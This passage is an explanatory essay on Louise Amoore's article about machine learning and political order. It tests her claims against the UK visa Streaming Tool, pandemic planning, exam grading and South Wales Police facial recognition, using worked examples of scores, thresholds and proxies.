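# Louise Amoore's "Machine learning political orders": the argument, its cases and its reception

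## What the article argues

*Machine learning political orders* (2022) is an article by Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University. It examines how politics changes when governments come to see their problems as problems for machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from examples. Amoore argues that machine learning not only gives states new tools but also changes what officials and citizens can recognise as a political problem, which closes off some claims and alternatives before anyone can argue for them. She calls this "foreclosure", and a politics that works this way a "machine learning political order".

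Amoore wrote *Cloud Ethics* (2020), a book about how algorithms act on people's data and how anyone might hold them to account. She also sat on the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises ministers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on the use of fingerprints, DNA, face images and similar data. Durham University's *Biometric data in the age of algorithms* dates her appointment to December 2017, while the Home Office's *Biometrics and Forensic Ethics Group Members* (2018) gives 26 March 2018. The group's *BFEG meeting minutes* for June 2023 record her unexpected resignation.

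Amoore wrote the article for "Disruption by Design", a forum in the *Review of International Studies*, the journal of the British International Studies Association. The political scientist Nicole Sunday Grove curated the forum and opened it with an essay on disruption as a mood. Grove (2022), in *Receding resilience*, describes a politics of continuous experiment in which "breaking things" passes for a moral good. Grove, Shah and Coward (2022), in *Introduction to the Special Section*, asked all the contributors what becomes of politics when disruption is the norm. The journal accepted Amoore's article on 17 December 2021, published it online on 15 February 2022 and printed it in the January 2023 issue (Review of International Studies, 2023). It was accepted almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Amoore has in mind systems that sort, score and predict, rather than ones that write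 essays or hold conversations.

### Rules and learned functions

The argument depends on a contrast between two ways of getting a computer to reach a decision. In a rules-based algorithm, people write the conditions in advance. Amoore's example, taken from a textbook by the computer scientist Ethem Alpaydin, sorts borrowers: if income is below X and savings are below Y, then high risk, else low risk. With invented thresholds of £20,000 for income and £5,000 for savings, a borrower who earns £18,000 and has £4,000 saved is high risk, while another with the same income and £5,100 saved is low risk. The rule is crude, but a borrower who reads it can see which conditions made her high risk, and she can argue that £5,000 is the wrong figure or that savings should not count.

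Deep learning uses a neural network, which is a set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Engineers give the network examples where they would once have written a rule, such as records of 50,000 past loans, each marked with whether the borrower repaid. From these examples the network learns features, which are patterns in the data that help it produce its output, without engineers designing them. Amoore quotes a passage in which the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton explain that a network that processes images typically detects edges in its first layer, arrangements of edges in its second, and parts of familiar objects in later layers.

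Suppose the loan network has learned two. One responds to irregular pay and shrinking balances, the other to long tenancies and punctual bills. (Real learned features seldom have such tidy names.) For a particular applicant the first has a strength of 0.8 and the second 0.3. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it affects the next step: here +2.5 for the first and −2.0 for the second, plus a constant of −0.5. The network adds these up:

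$$2.5 \times 0.8 \;-\; 2.0 \times 0.3 \;-\; 0.5 \;=\; 0.9$$

A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, converts 0.9 into a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.71. The bank then chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With the same model, this applicant is high risk if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.75.

The weights come from training. Suppose the applicant was a past borrower in the records who repaid, so the target output, the result the engineers want the model to produce, was 0. A score of 0.71 is then much too high. One training step might lower the first weight to 2.2, change the second to −2.1 and lower the constant to −0.86, which reduces the same person's score to 0.57. Training repeats these small adjustments across all the examples. It also adjusts the earlier layers, so the features change too.

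A refused borrower now has much less to challenge, because no written rule states the condition she failed and her score depends on weights fitted to data from thousands of strangers. Amoore adds, for social scientists, that older statistical models treated race, class or gender as variables that someone had to name and measure, whereas a network can derive groupings that nobody named.

The contrast is real, but Amoore overstates it. Much machine learning falls between the two, because people choose the variables by hand and the system learns the weights from data. A trained network is also as fixed as any written rule until somebody retrains it, so the same applicant gets 0.57 today and 0.57 next year. Amoore writes that machine learning systems "continually modify via their exposure to the surprises of new data". Some do, but whether a given government system does depends on how its operators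 run it, not simply on its use of deep learning.

### From postwar rules to the optimal function

Amoore begins her history after 1945, when, in her account, government and computing both rested on a faith in fixed rules that would give the same result whoever applied them. Her first example is Cold War decision theory. Strategists who feared that accident or lunacy might start a nuclear war hoped to replace fallible judgment with procedures, and she quotes a history of the period on their preference for rules "impervious to context and immune to discretion". She finds the same faith in New Deal regulation and in the entitlements of European welfare states, which needed invariant, repeatable calculation.

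The second example comes from the study of international politics. Ernst Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) examined the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and founded the theory of neo-functionalism. Its central idea, spillover, is that once states pool one function, such as coal and steel production, they come under pressure to pool related ones, such as transport, so each step of integration encourages the next. Amoore cites the political scientist Ben Rosamond, who found this logic "suggestive of automaticity", and notes that Haas later drew on cybernetics, the science of control through feedback.

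Amoore does not present these orders as benign. People wrote racial suspicion into the rules of counter-terrorism data mining after 2001, and she says she is "not nostalgic" for either the computing or the liberal international order that went with it. But she argues that ideas of democratic life and human rights also developed amid such rules.

This parallel between computing and institutions is suggestive, but it relies heavily on the words "function" and "rule", which mean different things in the two fields. A function in Haas is a job that an institution performs, while in mathematics it is a mapping from inputs to outputs. The rules of the international order are treaties and norms, which diplomats and courts interpret and which deliberately leave room for judgment; the world trade rules, for instance, let a state take measures that it considers necessary for its own security. Such rules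 are nearly the opposite of a procedure immune to discretion. The Haas evidence is also weaker than it looks, since the cybernetic remark that Amoore quotes comes from a 1975 article, published seventeen years after the book. She shows that some influential people admired algorithmic procedure, but she mostly asserts the larger claim that the institutions themselves ran on it.

Deep learning then displaces the rules. Amoore quotes Hinton's technical argument that for some problems "there may not be any rules" a programmer could write, so it is better to collect examples and let the machine find the patterns. She sees a political counterpart in the idea that some public problems have outgrown existing expertise. Officials who accept this idea move from asking what immigration policy should be to asking, in Amoore's example, which representation of all the immigration data is optimal for achieving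 a target of limited immigration. They set the target first and define the problem from it, a reversal that she calls retroactive design and illustrates with UK visa sorting.

Amoore takes the idea of a "double political foreclosure" from *Cloud Ethics*. The first foreclosure reduces many possibilities to a single output that seems to settle a difficult matter. In the loan case, the bank could offer a smaller sum, ask for a guarantor or change the terms, but the model reduces all of these options to 0.71. The second foreclosure happens earlier, because the system recognises people only through attributes it can already read in their data and so rules out certain claims in advance. A group of tenants might want to argue that insecure work is the fault of employers and should not count against a borrower. The model has no input for that argument, and it has already grouped the tenants by their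 pay patterns before any of them can make it.

The first half is hardly specific to deep learning, since Alpaydin's simple rule also reduces a life to "high" or "low". Anything new lies in the second half and in the lack of a written criterion that the tenants could challenge.

Amoore explains the loss of purpose by comparing neural networks to financial derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on an underlying asset, so a trader can buy and sell exposure to the price of wheat without owning any. She argues that neural networks treat social data similarly, computing functions "indifferent to the underlying context" whose results can then move from one field to another, as wheat futures move between traders. People come to value flexibility, and the link to any idea of a good society is lost. She also calls the model indifferent to success or failure, because it can always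 approximate some function.

The comparison works well for portability, since a firm can sell a pattern-matching system to a shopping centre and then to a police force. It overreaches on indifference. Training consists only of reducing error against a target, so a loan model that misjudges a third of its borrowers has failed by the only standard it has. The model is also likely to do worse on a population unlike the one in its training records, so context still affects it, much as the wheat harvest affects the futures price. But training doesn't test whether the target was worth pursuing. This narrower claim is enough for Amoore's argument about foreclosure and is much easier to defend.

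Finally, Amoore argues that a machine learning political order benefits from social fracture, because networks learn from variation and unrest, abuse and broken communities all produce fresh data. Her evidence is voter profiling by the firm Cambridge Analytica and the "indefinite trial" of police facial recognition, her term for a system that never leaves testing.

### Resonance or cause?

Amoore gives more than one account of how the computing and political halves of this history connect. She first denies that ideas from computer science cause changes in the state. She calls the relation "correlative" and describes the state as a "resonance chamber", a phrase from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, which entangles and amplifies the power of deep learning. Two pages later she writes that the move from rules to deep learning has been a "condition of possibility" for the undoing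 of rules-based orders, and she names Brexit, austerity and the digitalisation of welfare.

On an ordinary reading, "resonance" and "condition of possibility" do not fit together. If A is a condition of possibility for B, then B could not have happened without A, and no correlation can establish that. More charitably, Amoore may mean that each change made the other easier. A resonance chamber does have effects, since a guitar string is barely audible without the guitar, and she says in a footnote that she rejects a *linear* causal relation. "Condition of possibility" also has a softer use, which descends from Kant through Michel Foucault, for whatever makes an idea thinkable at a given time. On that reading, deep learning helped make a certain kind of automated, experimental welfare state imaginable, but did not bring about austerity.

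The two versions need different evidence. For resonance, a historian would look for officials who borrow the vocabulary of learning and optimisation, engineers who work on problems taken from the state, and money and staff that move between them. The historian would also look for signs that each side grew bolder as a result. Amoore offers some of this evidence. The stronger version needs cases where the dismantling would not have happened without deep learning, ideally compared with similar countries that lacked the technology and kept their institutions.

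The stronger version is hard to sustain because of the dates. British austerity began in 2010. The image-recognition result that made deep learning the leading method in that field came in 2012, and governments adopted the method widely only later. Amoore says that rules-based algorithms dominated public administration into the first decade of this century. Cuts to welfare states go back to the 1980s and did not depend on neural networks. Brexit fits the timing better, but the claim then depends on how much the profiling of voters achieved in 2016. The evidence in the article supports resonance at most. The argument about foreclosure does not depend on this history, because a single visa system could close off claims in the way Amoore describes even if deep learning had nothing to do with the fate of the postwar order.

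### Universal approximation

Amoore's argument has another gap where she explains why machine learning would spread to every political question. She writes that, according to computer science, a neural network can approximate "all existing functions", and so all political problems "can be figured as machine learning problems".

The result behind this is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a version for networks with a single hidden layer. Scale each of $n$ inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $f$ be any continuous function of them, meaning one without sudden jumps. Choose any margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. Then there is a network

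$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \,\sigma(y_j^{T}x + \theta_j)$$

whose output differs from $f(x)$ by less than $\varepsilon$ for every possible input. The $\alpha_j$ and $y_j$ are weights, the $\theta_j$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is a squashing function like the one that turned 0.9 into 0.71.

The phrase "all existing functions" is too strong, because the function must be continuous and the inputs must stay within bounds. Alpaydin's loan rule is itself an exception, because its output jumps when savings cross £5,000. Cybenko covers such cases with a weaker theorem, under which a network can approximate the rule except in a region of the inputs that can be made as small as one likes. He also sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. The theorem establishes that a good network exists but gives no method for finding one. The lecture notes *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial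 Intelligence* (2026) stress that it also leaves open how many units a given accuracy requires and whether training will ever find the right weights.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, polynomials, the sums of powers familiar from school algebra, can approximate every continuous function on a bounded domain, just as neural networks can. This ability therefore gives no more reason to treat all political problems as neural network problems than to treat them all as polynomial problems.

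A deeper problem is that the theorem assumes the target function $f$ already exists as a stable mapping. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) list this among its restrictions in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. (They use the point in a much larger argument that human-level general AI is impossible, which it cannot establish alone.) A bank assessing loans can define $f$ as the chance of default given the application. But there is no agreed list of correct outputs for a network to approximate when the question is "who should be allowed to settle here?" People disagree about what the answer should depend on, and some change their minds during the argument. An official can train a model on a measurable stand-in, such as the number of visas issued. She does not need the theorem to do this, and it gives her no reason to think the stand-in is a good one.

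Amoore could reasonably reply that a belief can have political power even when the inference behind it is bad. She partly makes this point later in the article, where she writes that the belief that networks can approximate any function becomes "a powerful political idea". A minister who thinks a model can handle anything will commission models for everything, and the departments that might have framed the question differently will lose staff and standing. Her phrase "can be figured as" fits this reading because it describes how people picture a problem, not whether the picture is accurate.

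The reply, though, turns a claim about mathematics into a claim about what ministers, civil servants and vendors believe, which takes documents and interviews to establish. It also makes foreclosure less complete than Amoore's language often suggests, because people can be persuaded to change their beliefs.

### International order and sovereignty

Amoore's closest evidence from an international organisation concerns UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. She quotes its publication *Disruption and Digital Revolution for Whom?* on the "competitive disruption" that digital technology brings to "obsolete" institutions with roots in the Second World War, and she mentions Project Jetson, the agency's system for predicting refugee movements. An agency that owes its existence to postwar rules would be a fair example of the resonance she has in mind if it started to describe those rules as a legacy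 problem. However, this is only one agency, and the question in the publication's title suggests that someone there had doubts.

The article has no worked-out theory of sovereignty, a state's final authority over its territory and the people in it, and barely uses the word. Amoore says outright that she is not claiming that algorithms have become political decision-makers. She implies that the minister still decides who may enter, but from choices that have already passed through a model, and that much of the real discretion lies with whoever set the model's target, chose the data and fixed the threshold.

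Some of those people work for companies, often foreign ones. Amoore notes that Palantir, Idemia, Nvidia and NEC use trials in one place to sell their systems in others. A country whose border force buys one may be applying distinctions that a network learned from another country's population and that its own parliament never voted on. This also affects relations between states, though Amoore does not say so. Other governments can object to the text of a published rule for refusing travellers, but a government that refuses them on a learned score can truthfully say that no rule singles out anybody's citizens.

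## Visa sorting and pandemic planning: starting from the target

Amoore takes the idea of retroactive design from Gilles Deleuze's remark that a problem always has "the solution it deserves". He meant that the way people state a problem settles in advance what could count as a solution. For example, whether ministers describe unemployment as a shortage of skills or of jobs determines whether they argue about training courses or public works. Michel Foucault called this framing "problematisation". People who share a framing can still disagree about plenty, and Amoore thinks postwar governments found many different answers, in housing, health and welfare, within a shared concern for stability and reconstruction.

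Amoore says machine learning reverses Deleuze's claim about problems and solutions, so that "the solution gets the problem it deserves". Training starts from a target output and works back to the weights. A government that thinks about immigration this way starts from a number, such as a cap, and no longer has to ask what a border should do, or for whom. Facts about migrants become inputs, and officials only have to decide how much each input should count.

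This skips a step, because a cap is a total and doesn't give any single application a right answer. In the loan example, each past borrower had a target output of 0 or 1, and training compared the scores with those targets. Suppose 10,000 people apply for visas and the cap is 6,000. A model could rank the applicants by risk, and officials could set the threshold to admit exactly 6,000. If the cap falls to 5,000, they move the threshold without changing the model's weights. Who gets in depends on the ranking, which depends on whether somebody chose to predict overstaying, crime, asylum claims or past refusals. That choice is still political, but it looks technical and few outsiders ever see it. I think this is the best version of Amoore's point.

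Governments also worked back from targets long before they had neural networks. David Cameron promised in 2010 to cut net migration to the tens of thousands, and his ministers then looked for rules that would meet that target. Machine learning can make this faster and cheaper.

### Missing a target and choosing the wrong one

Amoore adds that the output of a model built this way is "never a failure but only a signal", because somebody can always change a weight or move a threshold. She writes that even illness, racism and destitution stop counting as bad outputs.

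But a model can miss its target, as the loan model does when it misjudges borrowers, and training does not test whether the target was a good one. A model trained on ten years of visa refusals could match all of them with zero error, and so reproduce every unjust refusal in the records. Amoore partly grants this distinction between missing a target and choosing a bad one when she writes that technical and political failure are different things between which there is "slippage". She worries that a department will treat a wrong target as a missed one and keep tuning the model. Whether that happens depends on the department's officials, and the cases differ on this point.

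### The Streaming Tool

Her main case is the Streaming Tool, which the Home Office introduced in 2015. It rated the risk of each visa application as red, amber or green. If the rating was red, the caseworker was expected to examine the application more closely and had to justify an approval to a more senior officer, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

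One input was a secret list of nationalities. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race and generally forbids discrimination on that ground, but it lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. In 2020 the Home Office said it applied the list "in combination" with other criteria. These included risk data from its intelligence staff and local warning signs that intelligence and visa officials agreed at meetings and recorded in a log. But Foxglove, a legal campaign group, said that people of the listed nationalities automatically got a red rating, in a statement included in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*.

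Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) spent a long time getting information about the tool before JCWI began its legal challenge (Digital Freedom Fund, 2020). They argued that the minister had authorised only extra scrutiny, but that a red rating influenced the decision itself because it led caseworkers to look for reasons to refuse. They also argued that the tool was irrational because past refusals helped to put a nationality on the list.

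On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. JCWI and Foxglove had forced the withdrawal, but no court ruled on their argument. Amoore writes that they "successfully argued" that the nationality data were proxies for race and breached the Act. They did not need to show that nationality was a proxy, because the Act's definition of race already includes it.

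The figures don't support Amoore's further claim that a high-risk score effectively automated refusal, because about half of the red-rated applications succeeded. The UK Human Rights Blog gives success rates of 99.5% for green applications and 48.59% for red. The red figure may be the refusal rate, since the immigration minister, Caroline Nokes, told MPs that over 51% of applications marked for further scrutiny had resulted in a visa. The large gap between green and red doesn't show how much the rating influenced caseworkers, because a tool that picked out weak applications would produce a gap even if caseworkers ignored its ratings.

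### A flowchart, not a neural network

Amoore describes the tool as a model that learns "salient features and clusters" from data, but statements in Parliament contradict this. In the June 2019 debate, more than two years before the article came out, Nokes called it "an automated flowchart" of yes/no questions and denied that it involved machine learning (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 19th June 2019*, 2019). Seema Malhotra, answering for the Home Office on 28 October 2024, wrote that the system "did not use Artificial Intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Visas*, 2024).

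These statements all come from the government, which never published how the tool worked. Nokes also claimed that it was "not coding", which is hard to square with an automated tool. But the 2020 account of lists, meetings and logs fits a flowchart well, and Amoore offers no evidence of learned features. The tool was most likely a rules-based algorithm whose lists officials kept updating from statistics.

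Applicants could not inspect those rules either. The chief inspector of borders had recommended that the Home Office publish as detailed an explanation of the tool as possible. The Home Office accepted the recommendation, pointed to Nokes's speech and a letter she had written, and refused to release more. It said that disclosure would help people manipulate the system and would harm relations with other countries. Amoore argues that machine learning leaves people without a criterion they can challenge. In this case officials had written the criteria down, but applicants could not challenge them because the Home Office kept them secret.

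### Taking nationality out

The replacement system, introduced in August 2020, did not use nationality. Staff checked each application by hand for four attributes, which are set out in the borders inspector's report, *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). Applications with at least three went to junior officials as "non-complex", and the rest went to more senior officials as "complex".

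In an invented example, a teacher earns the equivalent of £3,000 a year and wants to spend two weeks with her sister in Leeds. The trip will cost her £900. A second teacher has the same job record and plans, but earns £12,000 and lives in a richer country whose citizens also need visas.

| Attribute | Teacher earning £3,000 | Teacher earning £12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in the European Economic Area or Schengen area, in the past five years | No | No |
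| Trip costs the applicant no more than 10% of annual income | No (30%) | Yes (7.5%) |
| Applicant or financial sponsor in work for the past two years | Yes | Yes |
| Stay of less than one month | Yes | Yes |
| Route | Complex | Non-complex |

Nobody entered a nationality, but the women went down different routes because wages differ between their two countries. Past travel can have the same effect, since a teacher whose compatriots often failed to get visas under the old tool is less likely to have a recent trip to Britain on her record.

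This matters for one of Amoore's central claims. She argues that removing a racist input from a purely rules-based system would "arguably substantially change the outputs", whereas a learned model can rebuild the same suspicion from other data, such as travel and family ties. She is right about the danger of proxies and wrong to confine it to learning. Four written conditions are enough. A learned model could be worse, since it might combine hundreds of weak proxies that no official had noticed, but that is a difference of degree. (The example shows how a proxy works, not how much it mattered; that would take the share of complex cases for each nationality.)

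The written version did have one advantage, because the Home Office published the four attributes. The poorer teacher could therefore have asked her sister to pay £700 of the cost. Her own share would then have been £200, or 6.7% of her income, and her application would have been non-complex. She could also have cited the rule and complained that the 10% test penalises people from poor countries.

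### Putting it back

The Home Office began using nationality again on 30 October 2021, with a new list under a ministerial authorisation. In November it added a Microsoft Access database that compared details from each application with the attributes and with "risk profiles", combinations of characteristics that officials associate with abuse. Neal found 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent people straight to the complex route. One covered people of a single nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular application centre. The justification was that about 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

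Since April 2023 the process has used nine attributes in two tiers. If no profile or single strong indicator has already routed an applicant, they need three of the nine, including at least one from the tier that officials can verify more easily. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) describes the system as "basic algorithms" and denies that it is machine learning. But the public version omits the tables of attributes, so the teacher could no longer work out what to change.

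The system was still running in 2025. Between January 2024 and June 2025 it routed 896,185 visit applications, 21.2% of the total, as complex, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of overstayers*. The Home Office had also extended it to some student, marriage and family routes. The government has described the tool inconsistently. Malhotra told Parliament that it used no AI, but seven weeks later, in December 2024, a press release included it under the headline *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*. The government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists it as "semi-automated".

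This history supports a different part of Amoore's work fairly well. In *The deep border*, Amoore (2021) argued that withdrawing a failed border system does not limit the politics behind it, because "a new layer can always be added". Nationality returned to visa routing in less than fifteen months, but it did so through a minister's signature and an office database, without the need for a neural network.

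JCWI's point about feedback also holds. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials list any nationality with a refusal rate above 12%. Caseworkers who saw no ratings would refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants of a certain nationality, or 10%. When they see red ratings, they refuse 150. The next year's refusal rate is therefore 15%, so the nationality stays on the list and its applicants get red ratings again, although nothing about them has changed.

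The present list uses a narrower set of refusals, mainly for deception, along with asylum claims. That weakens the feedback loop but doesn't end it, because officials who check one nationality's bank statements more often will find more of its forgeries. Asylum claims are also a doubtful target, because a system could predict them perfectly and still treat a person who needs protection as a harm to avoid. Inspectors found that the profiles contained no data on overstaying, because the Home Office's records were too poor, and a senior manager told them that asylum claims were a key focus partly because of their "measurability".

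But Amoore is too pessimistic when she writes that nothing really new can emerge from such challenges. Neal found that none of the profiles leading to the complex route relied on nationality alone and that each had an equality assessment, though ten of the 45 he received were overdue for review. Managers told his inspectors that the legal challenge had made them reconsider their approach. Officials could still use nationality, but the law made them justify each use in a document that an inspector could read.

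### Pandemic planning

Amoore's pandemic evidence is thinner. She quotes the UK's 2020 national data strategy, which described a "high watermark of data use" during the pandemic, and later discusses a photograph that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former adviser, released in May 2021. It shows a whiteboard from the early planning with the question "who do we not save?" written on it. In a machine learning model, she argues, that question becomes merely a parameter to adjust until demand fits the capacity of the National Health Service.

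The whiteboard is poor evidence for this because it shows officials asking a terrible moral question in plain words rather than hiding it in a model. Cummings did tell MPs that companies such as DeepMind had tools the government could use "off the shelf". But the best-known simulation of March 2020, from Imperial College London, was not a learned model. Epidemiologists wrote its assumptions about how people infect each other at home, at school and at work. They did work back from a limit, testing which restrictions would keep demand within intensive-care capacity, but they did not use deep learning to do it.

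Amoore then writes that people of Black and South Asian backgrounds in the UK were four times more likely to die from COVID-19. In May 2020 the Office for National Statistics published figures for deaths in England and Wales between 2 March and 10 April. After adjustment for age alone, the risk for Black men was 4.2 times that for white men, and the risk for Black women was 4.3 times that for white women. The ratios for the combined Bangladeshi and Pakistani group were 3.6 for men and 3.4 for women, and those for Indian people were lower still. Adjusting also for deprivation, household circumstances, health and similar factors reduced the ratios to 1.9 for Black men and women, 1.8 for Bangladeshi and Pakistani men, and 1.6 for Bangladeshi and Pakistani women.

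So her figure is right for Black people before the fuller adjustment and too high for South Asians. The lower ratios do not rule out discrimination, which may help to explain who lives in crowded housing or has poor health. But neither set of figures is evidence of what Amoore calls "algorithmic violence". To demonstrate that, she would need to show that a model's output changed who caught the virus or who received treatment.

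Project Jetson, the UN refugee agency's forecasting system, did use machine learning. It predicted the movement of displaced people in Somalia from data on conflict, weather and market prices, including the price of goats, which families tend to sell before they flee. An agency could use such a forecast to send food, or a government could use it to close a road. Amoore does not establish how anyone used the forecasts.

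The 2020 exam grades, which Amoore mentions only in passing, fit retroactive design better than any of these cases, though they involved no machine learning. After schools closed, the education secretary told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of previous years. Ofqual worked back from that target. For most A-level classes, it took the school's recent results, adjusted them for the pupils' earlier exam performance, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' rankings. A brilliant student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done. About 39% of A-level grades came out lower than the teachers' assessments. Ofqual had published its method, students could see how it had affected their grades, and they protested outside the Department for Education. Four days after results day,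 ministers dropped the calculated grades rather than tune the method further, and let students keep their teachers' assessments wherever those were higher.

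## Facial recognition and voter profiling: learning from disorder

The visa and pandemic cases are about how governments set systems up. Amoore uses police facial recognition and the voter profiling of 2016 to support her claim that machine learning also gains from disorder once a system is running. This claim is easier to test than most of hers, because it depends on whether the deployed system's weights changed in response to the disturbance or a person changed something around the system, such as a list of names, a threshold or an advertisement.

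### The indefinite trial

Amoore starts with IBM in the 1950s, where engineers tested software in-house (the "A" test) and then with users (the "B" test). Today's alpha and beta versions come from these tests. The purpose of such tests is to find faults, and in principle they end when the product ships. An indefinite trial has no such end because, in her account, each use on the public modifies the model.

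Amoore calls the older kind of testing probabilistic and the trial "possibilistic". A probabilistic planner asks how likely a missile is to hit a plane, while a possibilistic planner acts on what might happen, "however improbable". Bank regulators do something similar when they ask whether a lender would survive a crash that nobody expects.

She also draws on the French thinker Bruno Latour, who argued in a 2008 lecture that "to design is always to redesign", because designers always alter something that already exists. Latour admired this modesty and thought it an antidote to colonising. Amoore agrees that design works this way but doesn't share his admiration. If a police force can meet every objection by moving a threshold, it never has to consider doing without the system, and so "nothing revolutionary can emerge".

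The word "possibilistic" applies to only one part of facial recognition, the police decision to scan everyone in a shopping street in case somebody on a list walks past. The software is probabilistic, since it scores how likely two faces are to match and has error rates that engineers can measure. Judges can restrict the police decision without changing the software, as they did in 2020.

### Two days in Cardiff

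South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2017, using NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese firm NEC. The Court of Appeal described how it worked in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Officers compiled a watchlist for each deployment, mainly from custody photographs, and the software converted each face into a set of numbers. It did the same for everyone who passed the camera, then compared their faces with those on the watchlist and gave each comparison a similarity score. If a score reached the threshold, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The police may have scanned 500,000 faces in around 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them belonging to people of no interest to the force.

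Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had been in range of the cameras twice. On 21 December 2017 the police parked a van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area. Its watchlists contained 919 people, including effectively every crime suspect in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and the police made two arrests.

On 27 March 2018 the police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges had joined a protest. This time the watchlists included six people arrested at the previous year's event. The software correctly picked out one of them, a woman with a conviction for a false bomb report, and the police took no further action.

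The second deployment partly supports Amoore, because disorder at one event did influence the surveillance of the next. But officers made that connection themselves by drawing up a list, and they could have given the same six photographs to constables at the door.

Bridges lost in the Divisional Court in 2019. The Court of Appeal then upheld three of his five grounds. It held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law". It also held that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

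The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. The effect on him was minor and the potential benefits were great, according to the New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020). They also rejected a complaint about the force's policy document on sensitive data. He won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but not a ban.

Part of the judgment bears directly on the indefinite trial. The lower court had accepted the force's continuing review of its deployments as the right approach "in the context of a trial process". The Court of Appeal disagreed, writing that the equality duty is the same during a trial as at any other time, and that it is, if anything, more important for a public body to gather the relevant information during a trial.

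### Deletion, training and thresholds

Amoore writes of Bridges that each trial involved "storing his biometric data" and "modifying the sensitivity of the model". The first claim is misleading. If a face matched nobody, the system immediately deleted the image and the measurements, although the force kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days. The police could not check whether they had scanned Bridges, and accepted for pragmatic reasons that they had. "Storing" is right only in the sense that the system held biometric data for a moment, which the Divisional Court found was enough for privacy rights to apply.

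On the second point, NEC's witness, Paul Roberts, stated that the company trains the algorithm in its laboratories, releases a new version about once a year and does no further training at customers' sites. He had an interest in the answer, and the Court of Appeal did not decide between his evidence and that of Bridges's expert. Still, nothing in the court's account suggests that the network in the van learned from the shoppers, though a police force could change the threshold.

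An invented example shows the difference. Four people walk past a camera, and the software scores how closely each person's face matches the most similar face on the watchlist.

| Person | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on the watchlist, in good light | 0.72 | Correct match | Correct match |
| Man on the watchlist, hood up | 0.57 | Missed | Correct match |
| First stranger | 0.59 | No match | False match |
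| Second stranger | 0.56 | No match | False match |

The lower threshold catches the man in the hood but also produces two false matches. The scores are the same in both columns because no weight has changed. Suppose that both strangers are Black women, and that the network scores pairs of Black women too highly because its training data included few of them. The scores are biased at either threshold, but the bias causes no false matches until the threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.55, when it causes both.

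Bridges's expert was Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Amoore quotes him as testifying that such systems "will have a higher error rate" for women and people from ethnic minorities, and that adjusting the threshold may make them particularly sensitive for some groups. In the Court of Appeal's account, Jain was more cautious about bias. He said that unbalanced training data can cause it, but that he could not say whether this system discriminated because he had no access to NEC's data. No one proved that the software was biased, but Bridges won the point because the police had never tried to find out.

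Constable Dominic Edgell had looked at the 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The false alerts made up 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. Many of the women's false alerts came from two people on the watchlist with very generic features. Edgell recorded 98.5% of the people in the false alerts as "white north European" and saw no sign of bias. But the system had deleted the data of everyone who walked past without setting off an alert. Neither he nor anyone else could tell how many of them were women or Black, so nobody could calculate an error rate for any group.

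This is almost the opposite of what Amoore describes. The cameras may have scanned half a million faces, but the police still did not know afterwards whether the software treated people equally.

### From Cardiff to Croydon

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran a controlled test of a later version of NeoFace for the South Wales and London forces. Computer Weekly reported that, with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software falsely matched one person in 6,000. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that differences by race, age and gender were statistically insignificant at that setting or above. The results at lower settings supported Jain's point about thresholds. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and a significant imbalance appeared, with more Black people among those falsely matched, according to Biometric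 Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

The test produced one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. Errors were too rare for the test to compare groups, but ID Tech took the result to mean that the possibility of bias was "completely eliminated". In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces, eight of them for Black people. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be about 1%. Some of the imbalance may come from the watchlists, since a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match. The total is very low, but the imbalance still needs explaining.

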